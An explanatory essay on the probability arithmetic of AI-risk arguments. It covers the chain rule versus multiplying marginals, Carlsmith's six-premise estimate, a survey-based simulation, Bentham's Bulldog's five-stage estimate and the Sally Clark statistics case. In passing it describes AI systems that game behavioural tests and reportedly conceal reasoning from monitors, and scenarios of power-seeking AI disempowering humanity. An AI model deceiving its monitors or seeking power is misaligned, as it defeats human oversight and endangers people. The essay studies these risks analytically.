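# Combining the Probability That Alignment Is Hard with the Probability That Institutions Fail

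## The two premises and the rule for combining them

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend for them. Some researchers worry that this work will lag behind advances in AI capabilities, and that a very capable system with the wrong goals could kill most of humanity or permanently take power away from it. People who study this danger often try to estimate its probability, commonly by splitting it into separate claims, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the estimates.

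The argument in its simplest form has two premises: alignment is hard, and companies and governments fail to respond. If both are true, somebody builds and releases a powerful system that nobody can control, and catastrophe follows. Published versions are usually longer. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), for example, uses six premises, but two are enough to show how multiplying their probabilities can go wrong.

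### What the premises claim

The first premise, H, is that alignment is hard, in the sense that ordinary effort would not be enough to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue intended goals in time. "Ordinary effort" means roughly the research and testing that companies would do anyway, on the schedules that competition sets. H could be true even if ten more years, or ten times the staff, would solve the problem.

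Under H, for example, a company's new system might pass every behavioural test because it has learned what the testers penalise. The engineers suspect this and retrain it, and the suspicious behaviour disappears, but they still cannot tell whether they have changed the system's goals or only its behaviour. Something in this direction may already be happening. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* relays Axios reporting from November 2026 that some internal models at the two companies concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources are anonymous and the account is second-hand. Even if accurate, it would support H without establishing it, since ordinary effort might yet fix those models.

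The second premise, institutional failure (F), is that companies and governments do not take serious precautions, such as delaying or halting dangerous systems. For example, a safety team might report to its board that the newest model deceives its testers. A rival will release a comparable model within the month, so the board releases its own on schedule with a patch, and the regulator has no legal power to stop it. Employees who spoke to Axios similarly feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety.

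There are also recent examples of the opposite of F. OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Whether six weeks is a "serious" precaution is debatable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A forecaster who counts six weeks as serious will give F a lower probability than one who wants a halt of several years. Forecasters who haven't agreed on what "serious" means may mistake this difference in definition for a disagreement about institutions.

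Catastrophe could happen even if H and F are not both true, because a careless company could botch an easy problem or serious precautions could fail against a hard one. So if H and F together are sufficient for catastrophe, the probability that both hold is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

Suppose a commuter keeps a record of 100 working days. It rains on 30 of them. Her bus is late on 25 days, of which 18 are rainy and 7 are dry.

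The **marginal probability** of a late bus, written P(late), is 25 in 100, or 0.25, averaged over all weather. The **conditional probability** of a late bus given rain, written P(late|rain), is the share of rainy days on which the bus is late, 18 in 30, or 0.6. The **joint probability** of rain and a late bus is the share of all days that have both, 18 in 100, or 0.18.

Two claims are **independent** if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Rain and lateness would be independent if the bus were late on a quarter of both rainy and dry days. In this record it is late on 60% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, so they are far from independent.

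Now try to recover the joint probability by multiplying. The two marginals give 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, or seven and a half days, when the record contains eighteen. The mistake is easy to see with weather. The factor of 0.30 has already narrowed the field to rainy days, so the second factor has to be the lateness rate on those days, and 0.30 × 0.60 gives the correct 0.18. The general statement is the **chain rule**:

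P(H and F) = P(H) × P(F|H)

The rule P(H and F) = P(H) × P(F|H) holds whether or not H and F are independent, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(F|H) = P(H and F) / P(H). If H and F are independent, P(F|H) equals P(F), so multiplying the two marginals gives the right answer. The rule also works in the other order, as P(F) × P(H|F).

The rule does not require that H cause F. A late bus does not cause rain, but the commuter should still raise her probability of rain from 0.30 to 18 in 25, or 0.72, when she learns that the bus was late. Two claims can also depend on each other because something else affects both. For example, the opacity of AI systems might affect both alignment and the response to it.

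Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, make the same point with a castaway. Either of two shipping companies might send a boat to her island. Her chance of survival depends on how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not. The second company's general record would be a poor guide to this if, say, both companies sailed from one harbour and a single storm could keep both boats in port. The second company's reliability affects her survival only if the first boat never comes. Likewise, the behaviour of institutions matters to the two-premise argument only if alignment is hard.

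### One hundred futures

Suppose a forecaster thinks H is as likely as not. She pictures 100 equally likely futures and puts 50 in each row of a table. She also thinks institutions fail in 80% of the futures where alignment is hard and in 20% of those where it is not.

| | Institutions fail (F) | Institutions respond (not F) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard (H) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Alignment is not hard (not H) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
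| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

H and F occur together in 40 of the 100 futures, so their joint probability is 0.40. Each has a marginal probability of 0.5, so multiplying the marginals gives only 0.25 and misses 15 of the 40 bad futures. A forecaster might assign these probabilities if she thought, for instance, that a harder problem makes every precaution slower and more expensive.

Other people expect the opposite dependence, because a hard problem frightens people into acting. A reader of the blog Strange Loop Canon argued, for example, that a developer who knows a system is deceptive will try hard not to build it as an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals by its own actions. Suppose institutions fail in 30% of the futures where alignment is hard, and in 70% of the futures where it is not hard and nothing has alarmed them.

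| | Institutions fail (F) | Institutions respond (not F) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard (H) | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Alignment is not hard (not H) | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The marginals and their product, 0.25, are unchanged, but the joint probability is now 0.15, so multiplying the marginals *overstates* the danger by 10 percentage points. Institutions still fail half the time in this table, but mostly in worlds where alignment is not hard and, on this argument, their failure does no harm.

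So estimating P(H) and P(F) separately, however carefully, is not enough to determine the joint probability. Even if both are 0.5, it could be anything from 0 (institutions fail only when alignment is easy) to 0.5 (they fail exactly when it is hard).

### The size of the error

How far off the product of marginals is depends on two things, which a short derivation separates. The marginal probability of institutional failure is an average over the two kinds of world, with the probability of each kind as its weight:

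P(F) = P(H) × P(F|H) + P(not H) × P(F|not H)

The joint probability minus the product of marginals is

P(H) × P(F|H) − P(H) × P(F) = P(H) × [P(F|H) − P(F)]

Put the average in place of P(F) inside the bracket. Since 1 − P(H) is P(not H), the bracket becomes P(not H) × [P(F|H) − P(F|not H)], and so:

**joint − product = P(H) × P(not H) × [P(F|H) − P(F|not H)]**

The first factor, P(H) × P(not H), measures how uncertain the forecaster is about whether alignment is hard. It peaks at 0.25 when she gives even odds and shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty either way. The bracketed term measures how much the probability of institutional failure depends on whether alignment is hard. It is positive if hard alignment makes failure more likely, negative if it makes failure less likely, and zero if the two are independent. The error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 in the first table and 0.5 × 0.5 ×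 (−0.4) = −0.10 in the second.

Since the bracket lies between -1 and 1, the error is never more than 0.25. But even a small error can be large relative to the true joint probability when that probability is small. If a forecaster keeps the conditional probabilities from the first table but thinks alignment is probably fine, with P(H) = 0.05, then P(F) is 0.23, the product of the marginals is 0.0115, and the true joint probability is 0.04. The error is under three percentage points, but the joint probability is about three and a half times the product. With P(H) = 0.95, the error is the same size, but it hardly matters because the product is 0.73 and the joint probability is 0.76.

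A pessimist about alignment thinks it is hard in nearly all futures, so her probability of institutional failure, averaged over all futures, is already close to P(F|H). An optimist's average comes almost entirely from futures where alignment is easy, so it is a poor guide to how institutions would act if alignment were hard. The error therefore matters most, in proportion, to people who think the risk is low.

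### What an institutional estimate is an estimate of

All this assumes that the forecaster knows which probability she has written down, but this is often unclear. "How likely are institutions to fail?" could mean P(F), the average over every way the world might be, or P(F|H), the chance of failure if alignment is hard. Someone who has just spent an hour reading about deceptive models will probably answer with a hard problem in mind. Her answer is then P(F|H), and multiplying it by P(H) is correct. If she also raised it because hard alignment makes failure more likely, she would count that consideration twice.

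Suppose that she says 0.8 and puts P(H) at 0.5. If the 0.8 is P(F|H), the joint probability is 0.40. If it is P(F), the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50 without more information. Asking what her answer would be if alignment turned out to be easy usually settles which one she meant. If she says it would fall to 0.2, the 0.8 was P(F|H), not an average over both kinds of world.

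Statements by the institutions themselves have the same ambiguity. In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", which on its own sounds like evidence for a high P(F). But in the same sentence he gave as one reason his belief that it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as WPXI reported. He was describing Anthropic's policy while its leaders believe that H is false, and promising that they would stop if they came to think it true.

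A chief executive's promise about his own company is weak evidence. The promise also depends on the company *believing* H, whereas P(F|H) is conditional on H being true, and alignment could be hard without anyone at the company recognising it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies would recognise a hard problem half the time, and would fail to act in 20% of those cases and in 90% of the cases where they missed it. Then P(F|H) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. A forecaster who considered only the cases where companies recognised the problem would have estimated 0.2.

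Mistaking conditional probabilities for marginal ones can also lead people to see errors that aren't there. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* is a critical review of a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. The reviewer estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity by combining estimates for several stages. These include a 70% chance that researchers solve alignment even if current methods do not deliver it by default, and roughly even odds that a dramatic accident leads governments to shut AI development down. A commenter objected that the reviewer had combined the stages "as if they're independent". But the reviewer had said that each probability was conditional on the other safeguards not working out, and multiplying such probabilities does not assume independence. The calculation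 cannot show whether the reviewer really imagined those failures before choosing each number, because a figure of 0.5 could be either a marginal or a conditional probability.

### Three views on how to proceed

Some people estimate each factor separately and multiply. A Strange Loop Canon post estimates AI risk this way, and its author told a reader that it had "assumed independence implicitly" and that allowing for some dependence had not changed the rough result much. Others, including Carlsmith and Cappelen et al., hold that each estimate should assume the earlier premises are true, as the chain rule requires. Still others distrust staged estimates even when forecasters do condition them. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* raises the worry that enough stages, with false modesty about each one, can make almost any event sound improbable.

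## Estimating each probability separately and multiplying

The simplest way to combine the two premises is to estimate P(H) and P(F) separately and multiply them. This ignores any dependence between the premises, but there are decent reasons to do it anyway.

One advantage of estimating the premises separately is that they belong to different fields. A machine learning researcher may know a lot about whether training can give a system the intended goals but very little about how regulators behave, while a political scientist may be in the opposite position. If each estimates one premise, neither has to guess about the other's subject. There is also more evidence for estimating P(F) than P(F|H). Historians can count how often companies and governments have delayed dangerous products, but nobody has a record of how they behave when alignment is hard.

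The arithmetic is also easy to check. A reader who thinks 0.5 is too high for H can put in 0.2 and redo the multiplication in her head, which she couldn't do if she were given only a final estimate of "about 10%".

Multiplying the marginals causes little error when the dependence is weak. Suppose institutions fail in 55% of the futures where alignment is hard and in 45% of the others. If P(H) is 0.5, the product of the marginals is 0.25 and the true joint probability is 0.275. By the error formula in the previous section, the error from a gap of 0.1 between the two conditional probabilities is at most 2.5 percentage points. Raising P(H) from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the joint probability by 5.5 points, and sensible people disagree about P(H) by much more than that. If the dependence is this weak, a forecaster should spend her time on P(H).

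The division of labour works less well than it seems, though, because an estimate of P(F) already depends on an estimate of P(H). Say the political scientist thinks institutions fail in 80% of the futures where alignment is hard and in 20% of the others. She knows little about the technical question, so she gives H even odds and reports P(F) = 0.5. The machine learning researcher puts P(H) at 0.1. Multiplying their answers gives 0.05, but his view of alignment and her view of institutions together imply 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. She should have reported the 0.8, which does not depend on anyone's estimate of P(H).

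### When the error matters

The table keeps the political scientist's conditional probabilities, P(F|H) = 0.8 and P(F|not H) = 0.2, and varies P(H).

| P(H) | P(F) | Product of marginals | True joint probability | True joint ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.026 | 0.08 | 3.1 |

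The errors at 0.9 and 0.1 are the same size, about 5.4 percentage points, but the optimist's error is more likely to change a decision. An optimist who would support a pause in AI development only if the risk exceeded 5% would oppose it at 2.6% and support it at 8%. Few precautions seem to make sense at 72% but not at 67%.

The last column has a simple form. Dividing the chain rule by the product of the marginals gives:

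**joint ÷ product = P(F|H) / P(F)**

The ratio P(F|H) / P(F) is how many times more likely institutional failure is when alignment is hard than on average. In this example, as P(H) falls towards zero, P(F) falls towards 0.2, so the ratio rises towards 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

If hard alignment makes institutions *more* careful, the optimist instead overestimates the joint probability. With P(F|H) = 0.3, P(F|not H) = 0.7, and P(H) still at 0.1, P(F) is 0.66 and the product P(H)P(F) is 0.066, more than twice the true 0.03.

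### What two separate estimates can establish

A forecaster who has only the two marginals cannot work out this ratio, because she doesn't have P(F|H). She can still put limits on the joint probability. H and F cannot occur together more often than the rarer of them occurs, so the joint probability is at most the smaller marginal. There may also be a minimum. If H holds in 90 futures out of 100 and F holds in 74, then at least 64 futures must have both, because only 10 futures lack H. In general:

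max(0, P(H) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(H and F) ≤ min(P(H), P(F))

The pessimist in the top row of the table can therefore be sure that the joint probability is between 0.64 and 0.74, which is precise enough for most purposes. With both marginals at 0.5, the limits are 0 and 0.5, as in the previous section. The optimist in the bottom row can conclude only that the joint probability is between 0 and 0.1.

Assuming independence is a strong claim about the world, even for someone who knows nothing about how the premises are related, because it implies that discovering alignment is hard would tell her nothing about how governments will behave. *What are the odds?* (2025) raises a similar problem for models that treat humanity's protection as a stack of layers, each with some chance of failing. If the failure of one layer causes another to fail, there may effectively be only two layers where the model counts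 four. Alignment research and institutions are two such layers, and H and F describe their failures.

Wrongly assuming independence can cause a much larger error when there are more premises. In an online discussion of the multiple-stage fallacy (Yudkowsky's name for making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and multiplying moderate probabilities), one participant blamed people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Another replied that the larger error was treating the probabilities as independent. He imagined a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one in three, because the first bean shows the colour of the rest. Treating the draws as independent gives (1/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

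The jar is an extreme case, since H does not completely determine F. An invented example also can't show which mistake does more harm in actual forecasts, so it helps to look at a published estimate.

### A simulated estimate

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that the health economist Bates posted under the name Froolow, estimates the chance that an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe. Bates turned Carlsmith's argument into six survey questions, each conditional on the steps before it, as the chain rule requires. Forty-two readers of online communities that discuss AI risk answered. The average answers ranged from 57% (that a misaligned AI would grow powerful enough to disempower humanity permanently) to 97% (that people would have strong incentives to build advanced AI). The product of these six averages was 18.7%. When Bates asked for the probability of the whole chain in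 a single question, the average answer was 23.2%.

To account for the wide disagreement among respondents, Bates ran 5,000 simulations. In each, he picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions, then multiplied the six answers. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed the method to explain why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. One low answer is enough to make a run's result low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and the sixth answer cannot raise it. Just over half of the runs came out below 3%, and Bates's headline estimate was about 1.6%.

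Bates sampled the stages independently, even though he had worded the questions conditionally. A run that drew a pessimist's answer on alignment was as likely to draw an optimist's answer on containment as a pessimist's. He admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, trying to reach advanced AI by simulating a human brain could affect both whether researchers succeed and how easy the result is to align. He tried a correction, decided that the problem wasn't fatal, and left it to someone better at statistics.

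One reader pressed him on this with two imaginary respondents. Aida answers 10% to all six questions and Bjorn answers 99%, so her overall estimate is one in a million and his is 94%. Giving equal weight to their overall estimates puts the risk at 47%, but the reader calculated that combining them stage by stage gives about 0.4%. Mixing their answers at random ignores that Aida and Bjorn probably disagree because they have different pictures of AI, so if Bjorn is wrong about the first stage, there is reason to trust him less on the others.

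Bates called this "unquestionably the strongest argument" against using the method here. He replied that the survey answers correlated more than chance would explain, but most of the correlation involved the alignment question and was too weak to overturn his result. Another reader then suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers together and comparing the outcome with the simulation as a check, which Bates did.

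| | Answers mixed across respondents | Each respondent's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

He concluded that independence might be lowering his result by about half, and thought this tolerable in an estimate that was already uncertain by a factor of ten. That is reasonable if the aim is only to show that low-risk worlds are common, but it is a large error for someone who wants a single probability. The comparison is rough because some respondents skipped questions. The 17.3% may also be wrong, because a gloomy person may answer every question gloomily whether or not the facts are connected, and mixing the answers would remove some of that bias.

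Most of the fall to 1.6% comes instead from Bates's use of the geometric mean of odds. This average multiplies the odds from all n runs and takes the nth root, so runs near zero lower it much more than they lower a simple average. A critic illustrated the problem with a game where two coins must both land heads. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The player's chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. She should bet as if it were 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%.

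Bates replied that he saw no principled reason to prefer one average to the other, and that the whole spread of results mattered more. The critic is right about the single probability, because probabilities across possible worlds combine by simple average, as P(F) does. The geometric mean does have defenders as a way of pooling different people's forecasts. In this survey, assuming independence cut the simple average by a little under half, and using the geometric mean instead cut the result by a further factor of six.

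### The Sally Clark case

Multiplying separate probabilities has also gone wrong in court. On 9 November 1999, a jury at Chester Crown Court convicted Sally Clark of smothering her two infant children. The forensic evidence conflicted and the jury split 10–2, according to Watkins's BMJ editorial *Conviction by mathematical error?*.

The paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow, an expert witness for the prosecution, told the jury how unlikely it was that both children had died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death). SIDS is the sudden death of a baby that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation. The risk of one cot death in an affluent, non-smoking family like the Clarks was 1 in 8,543. Meadow squared this figure to get 1 in 73 million for two.

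Plus Magazine calculated that, at this probability, such a double death would happen less than once a century in England. The Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom* likens the odds to those of backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National four years in a row and winning each time. But races a year apart are more or less independent, whereas two babies born to the same parents share genes and usually a home.

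The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected publicly that squaring the figure would be valid only if cot deaths arose independently within families, and that Meadow had offered no evidence that they did. There were strong reasons to expect the opposite, since unknown genetic or environmental factors might make a second death in the same family much more likely. The Society said the error was probably "very large, and in one particular direction". It also warned against reading 1 in 73 million as the chance that Clark was innocent. Two murders in one family are also very rare, so the jury had to compare the two explanations.

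A court had already upheld the conviction on appeal when the Royal Statistical Society wrote its *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002). A second appeal succeeded in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results from one of the children. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Learning from the Sally Clark case*, the court also concluded that Meadow's figure had unduly influenced the jury.

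Later research measured the dependence that Meadow had assumed did not exist. Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died*, used Danish registers covering about 2.7 million births between 1978 and 2016. They identified 2,384 siblings of children who had died of SIDS, eight of whom also died of SIDS. After adjustment for sex, age and calendar year, the siblings' risk was 4.27 times that of the general population.

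This ratio corresponds to P(F|H) / P(F), with a first cot death in the family in place of H and a second in place of F. If it applied to a family like the Clarks, the risk of a second death would be about 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 8,543, and the chance of two deaths would be about 1 in 17 million. Because the ratio is based on only eight deaths, its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.13 to 8.53, which puts the chance of two deaths between roughly 1 in 34 million and 1 in 9 million. The researchers could not control for smoking or sleeping conditions. They also noted that some deaths recorded as SIDS may have had other causes, including suffocation by a parent, which could raise or lower the ratio.

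Solicitors Journal gives 1 in 1,300 for a first cot death and 1 in 100 for a second, which multiply to 1 in 130,000, about 560 times as frequent as Meadow claimed. Most of the difference comes from the second factor, and some comes from the first, since 1 in 1,300 is not specific to affluent, non-smoking families.

The Danish researchers had data on nearly four decades of births, and their ratio could still be anywhere from two to almost nine. Nobody has comparable records of how companies and governments behave when alignment is hard. A forecaster who multiplies the two marginals therefore has no data from which she could discover her mistake, and she can estimate P(F|H) only by thinking directly about the futures in which alignment is hard.

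## Estimating each premise on the supposition that the earlier ones hold

Following the chain rule means thinking about those futures directly. The forecaster estimates the first premise on its own, then estimates each later premise as though the earlier ones had already come true. For three premises, A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

If we write each conditional probability on the right as a fraction, everything cancels except P(A and B and C), and the same happens with any number of premises. The hard part is producing estimates that really are conditional.

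### Six premises about power-seeking AI

In 2021 Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used this method to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would let them do. Here, a misaligned APS system is one that would seek power in unintended ways if deployed.

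The last column of the table starts with 1,000 imagined futures and shows how many remain after each premise.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, supposing the premises above it | Futures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| 3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
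| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 51 |

Each percentage is a share of the futures in the row above it, so the 65% for premise 4 is a share of the 208 futures in which the first three premises hold.

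The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. When he used low and high guesses for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10% without changing the six numbers, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% would have raised the total that much, and so would smaller increases in several premises.

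### Where institutions come in

None of the six premises is simply institutional failure (F), but institutions affect three of them.

Premise 3 is mostly the claim that alignment is hard (H). But it also includes the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy", and how attractive a risky system looks depends on who is deciding and what they stand to lose. Carlsmith expects regulation, legal liability and fear of a public backlash to make developers less willing to deploy systems they are unsure about. Premise 3 could therefore hold in one country but not in another with identical engineering, if only one of them made developers pay for damage their systems caused.

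Against this, he points to how useful such systems would be. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are smarter than people and rewarding them with food for designing vaccines and business strategies. The chimps don't care about helping anyone and would seize power if that got them more food. But once a pandemic starts, the pressure to use them grows, and anyone who refuses falls behind rivals who use them.

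Premise 4 depends on institutions more directly. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots, meaning visible and survivable cases of AI misbehavior, before any system does a trillion dollars of damage. So premise 4 can be true only if people don't respond adequately to those warnings. He is pessimistic about international coordination, citing the record on climate change. He also expects the least careful developers to deploy first and the others to follow to avoid being left behind.

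Premise 5 is about whether people can still correct the problem after a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. That is still well short of humanity losing control altogether. Carlsmith thinks the world might "get its act together" at that point, but he is far from certain of it.

The closest figure in his report to P(F|H) is the product of premises 4 and 5, 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26. He estimates that in about a quarter of the futures where misaligned systems are tempting and easier to build than aligned ones, the systems do enormous damage and nobody stops them. His probability that institutions fail in those futures may well be higher than 26%, because premises 4 and 5 can also be false for technical reasons. For instance, the misaligned systems might have limited abilities or pursue only short-term goals, in which case a government could be careless without disaster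 following.

### What the supposition changes

Carlsmith conditions most explicitly at premise 4. He writes that the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" once he supposes premises 2 and 3, because developers are then probably building systems that are both misaligned and tempting to deploy.

An estimate of premise 4 averaged over all 1,000 futures in the table would be far below 65%, because it would include the 792 in which an earlier premise fails. In 350 of those, nobody can build an APS system, so no APS system can do any damage. In another 130, nobody has a strong reason to build one. In the remaining 312, aligned systems are not much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones.

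The estimate for premise 5 is conditional on even more. By that stage, there have been warning shots without an adequate response, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. A forecaster estimating whether governments would regain control therefore has to imagine governments that have already failed once, rather than today's governments on an ordinary day.

Carlsmith's appendix also provides a small check on his conditioning. It restates the argument with three premises: that people can build APS systems (65%), that aligned ones are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones (35%), and that the misaligned ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). He explains in a footnote that he lowered the difficulty premise from 40% to 35% because the shorter version no longer supposes strong incentives, and without them a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive.

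From these figures it is possible to work out roughly what he thinks when incentives are weak. The 35% is an average over the futures with strong incentives and those without, so if x is the probability of the difficulty premise in the futures without:

0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x

This gives x = 0.15, so the probability of the difficulty premise falls from 40% to about 15% when nobody has much reason to build the systems. The 15% is approximate, because he seems to round to the nearest five percentage points, but the probability clearly falls.

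Carlsmith's estimates for the three premises multiply to 4.6%, which he also reports as about 5%. This should not be lower than the 5.1% from the six premises, since any future that satisfies all six also satisfies the three, but the gap is small enough to be rounding. Carlsmith doubted that re-estimating with three premises removed much bias, because he had become used to thinking in terms of the six.

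A hypothetical case shows how much the conditioning matters. Suppose a forecaster accepts his numbers for premises 1, 2, 3 and 6, but estimates premises 4 and 5 without supposing anything. She asks herself how likely it is that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 and says 30%. She asks how likely they are to disempower humanity and says 15%. These two numbers are invented. The product is then:

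0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 0.9%

That is nearly six times lower than 5.1%, even though she may agree with Carlsmith about everything that would happen in the futures where the early premises hold. Her 15% is low partly because she doubts that anyone will build such systems, so multiplying it by the probabilities of premises 1 to 3 counts that doubt twice.

The invented figures are also on the high side. In the table, the first four premises all hold in only 135 of 1,000 futures, and the first five in 54. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith completely, and thought the damage could happen no other way, would therefore put premise 4 at 13.5% and premise 5 at 5.4% without assuming that the earlier premises hold. Replacing the conditional figures for those two premises with these gives a product of about 0.14%.

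### A five-stage estimate

The 2.6% risk estimate comes from a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He lists five things that could prevent catastrophe and gives each a probability. Each row of the table instead shows the chance that the safeguard fails.

| Stage | Probability, supposing the stages above it | Futures remaining, from 1,000 |
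|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone builds superintelligent AI agents | 90% | 900 |
| 2. Ordinary training does not align them | 30% | 270 |
| 3. More sophisticated methods do not align them either | 30% | 81 |
| 4. No near miss leads people to shut the technology down | 40% | 32 |
| 5. The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 26 |

Stages 2 and 3 together correspond roughly to H, and stage 4 to F. He puts stage 4 at 40% because he believes dramatic near misses would lead to a shutdown. He can revise each of the five figures separately. For example, he raised stage 5 from 70% to 80% after learning that a personal computer could probably run an advanced model, and this raised his total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

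The two forecasters differ mainly on alignment itself, where Bentham's Bulldog gives 9% and Carlsmith gives 40%. Once alignment has gone badly, Bentham's Bulldog gives a 32% chance that the rest follows (0.4 × 0.8), and Carlsmith gives about 25% (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). On these figures, Bentham's Bulldog has slightly less faith in institutions, though the totals alone might suggest the opposite. The comparison is rough. The 9% is the chance that nobody solves the problem at all, whereas the 40% is the chance that aligned systems are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones, and some developers might still succeed in building aligned ones. The dates differ too. Carlsmith stops at 2070, while Bentham's Bulldog told the critic who wrote *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that he had in mind any time until the very distant future.

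### The charge of assuming independence

Bentham's Bulldog wrote that if each of the five stages had a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance of all five going wrong would be only 59%. In reply, a commenter accused Bentham's Bulldog of treating the stages "as if they're independent", and expected mistakes in the 90% predictions to be correlated.

The charge misdescribes the calculation. Bentham's Bulldog includes a general note about conditioning, and he also words several stages as conditionals. He gives a 70% chance of solving alignment "even if we don't get it by default", and a 60% chance of a shutdown "given misalignment from other steps". *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* restates the stages as explicit conditionals, and Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the restatement was accurate. If 90% is the conditional probability at every stage, then 59% is the right answer.

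Correlated mistakes are still a real worry, and the conditional estimates should account for them. For example, a forecaster might give even odds to two pictures of AI, one in which all five stages are certain to go wrong and another in which each has an 80% chance of going wrong, regardless of the others. She therefore puts the first stage at 90%. If it does go wrong, that is slight evidence for the gloomier picture, so her probability for the second stage should rise to 91%. By the same reasoning, her probabilities for the next three, each assuming that the earlier stages went wrong, should be about 92%, 93% and 94%. The product of all five is 66%.

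The conditional probabilities already account for the correlation, so it needs no separate correction. But if she assigns 90% to each of the five stages because each looks that likely before anything has happened, she gets 59% and makes the mistake the commenter had in mind.

Among Bentham's Bulldog's own numbers, the doubtful ones are the two 70% figures for alignment. If ordinary training fails, its failure is some evidence that alignment is hard in general, so the more sophisticated methods should look less promising. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he gives even odds to an easy world, where each approach works 95% of the time, and a hard world, where each works 45% of the time. Each approach then works 70% of the time on average. But once ordinary training has failed, the odds are 11 to 1 that he is in the hard world, and the chance that the other methods work drops to 49%.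 His total would be 4.4% instead of 2.6%.

This doesn't show that he made the mistake. He might have first given sophisticated methods an 85% chance of working, then lowered it to 70% after imagining that ordinary training had failed. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objects that people can tell themselves they are conditioning without actually doing it. That is fair, but it is an objection to how a forecaster applies the rule, not to the rule itself.

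### Why divide the question at all

Yudkowsky's criticism that staged estimates tend to come out too low has led some people to distrust the multiplication itself. A participant in one online discussion jokingly called this mistaken belief that the chain rule is false "the multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The participant agreed that people go wrong by treating optional stages as required, or by failing to condition each estimate on the earlier stages. To estimate D, the participant suggested first imagining being in the world where A, B and C have come true and asking what one would have learned there.

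The same participant gave an example of how much that can matter. A development team notices a problem and fixes it, then does the same with a second and a third. Because the team caught each problem only after it had happened, its record is a reason to doubt that it will prevent a fourth. A team that had prevented the first three would deserve more confidence. A forecaster who supposes only that the team dealt with the first three problems misses this difference.

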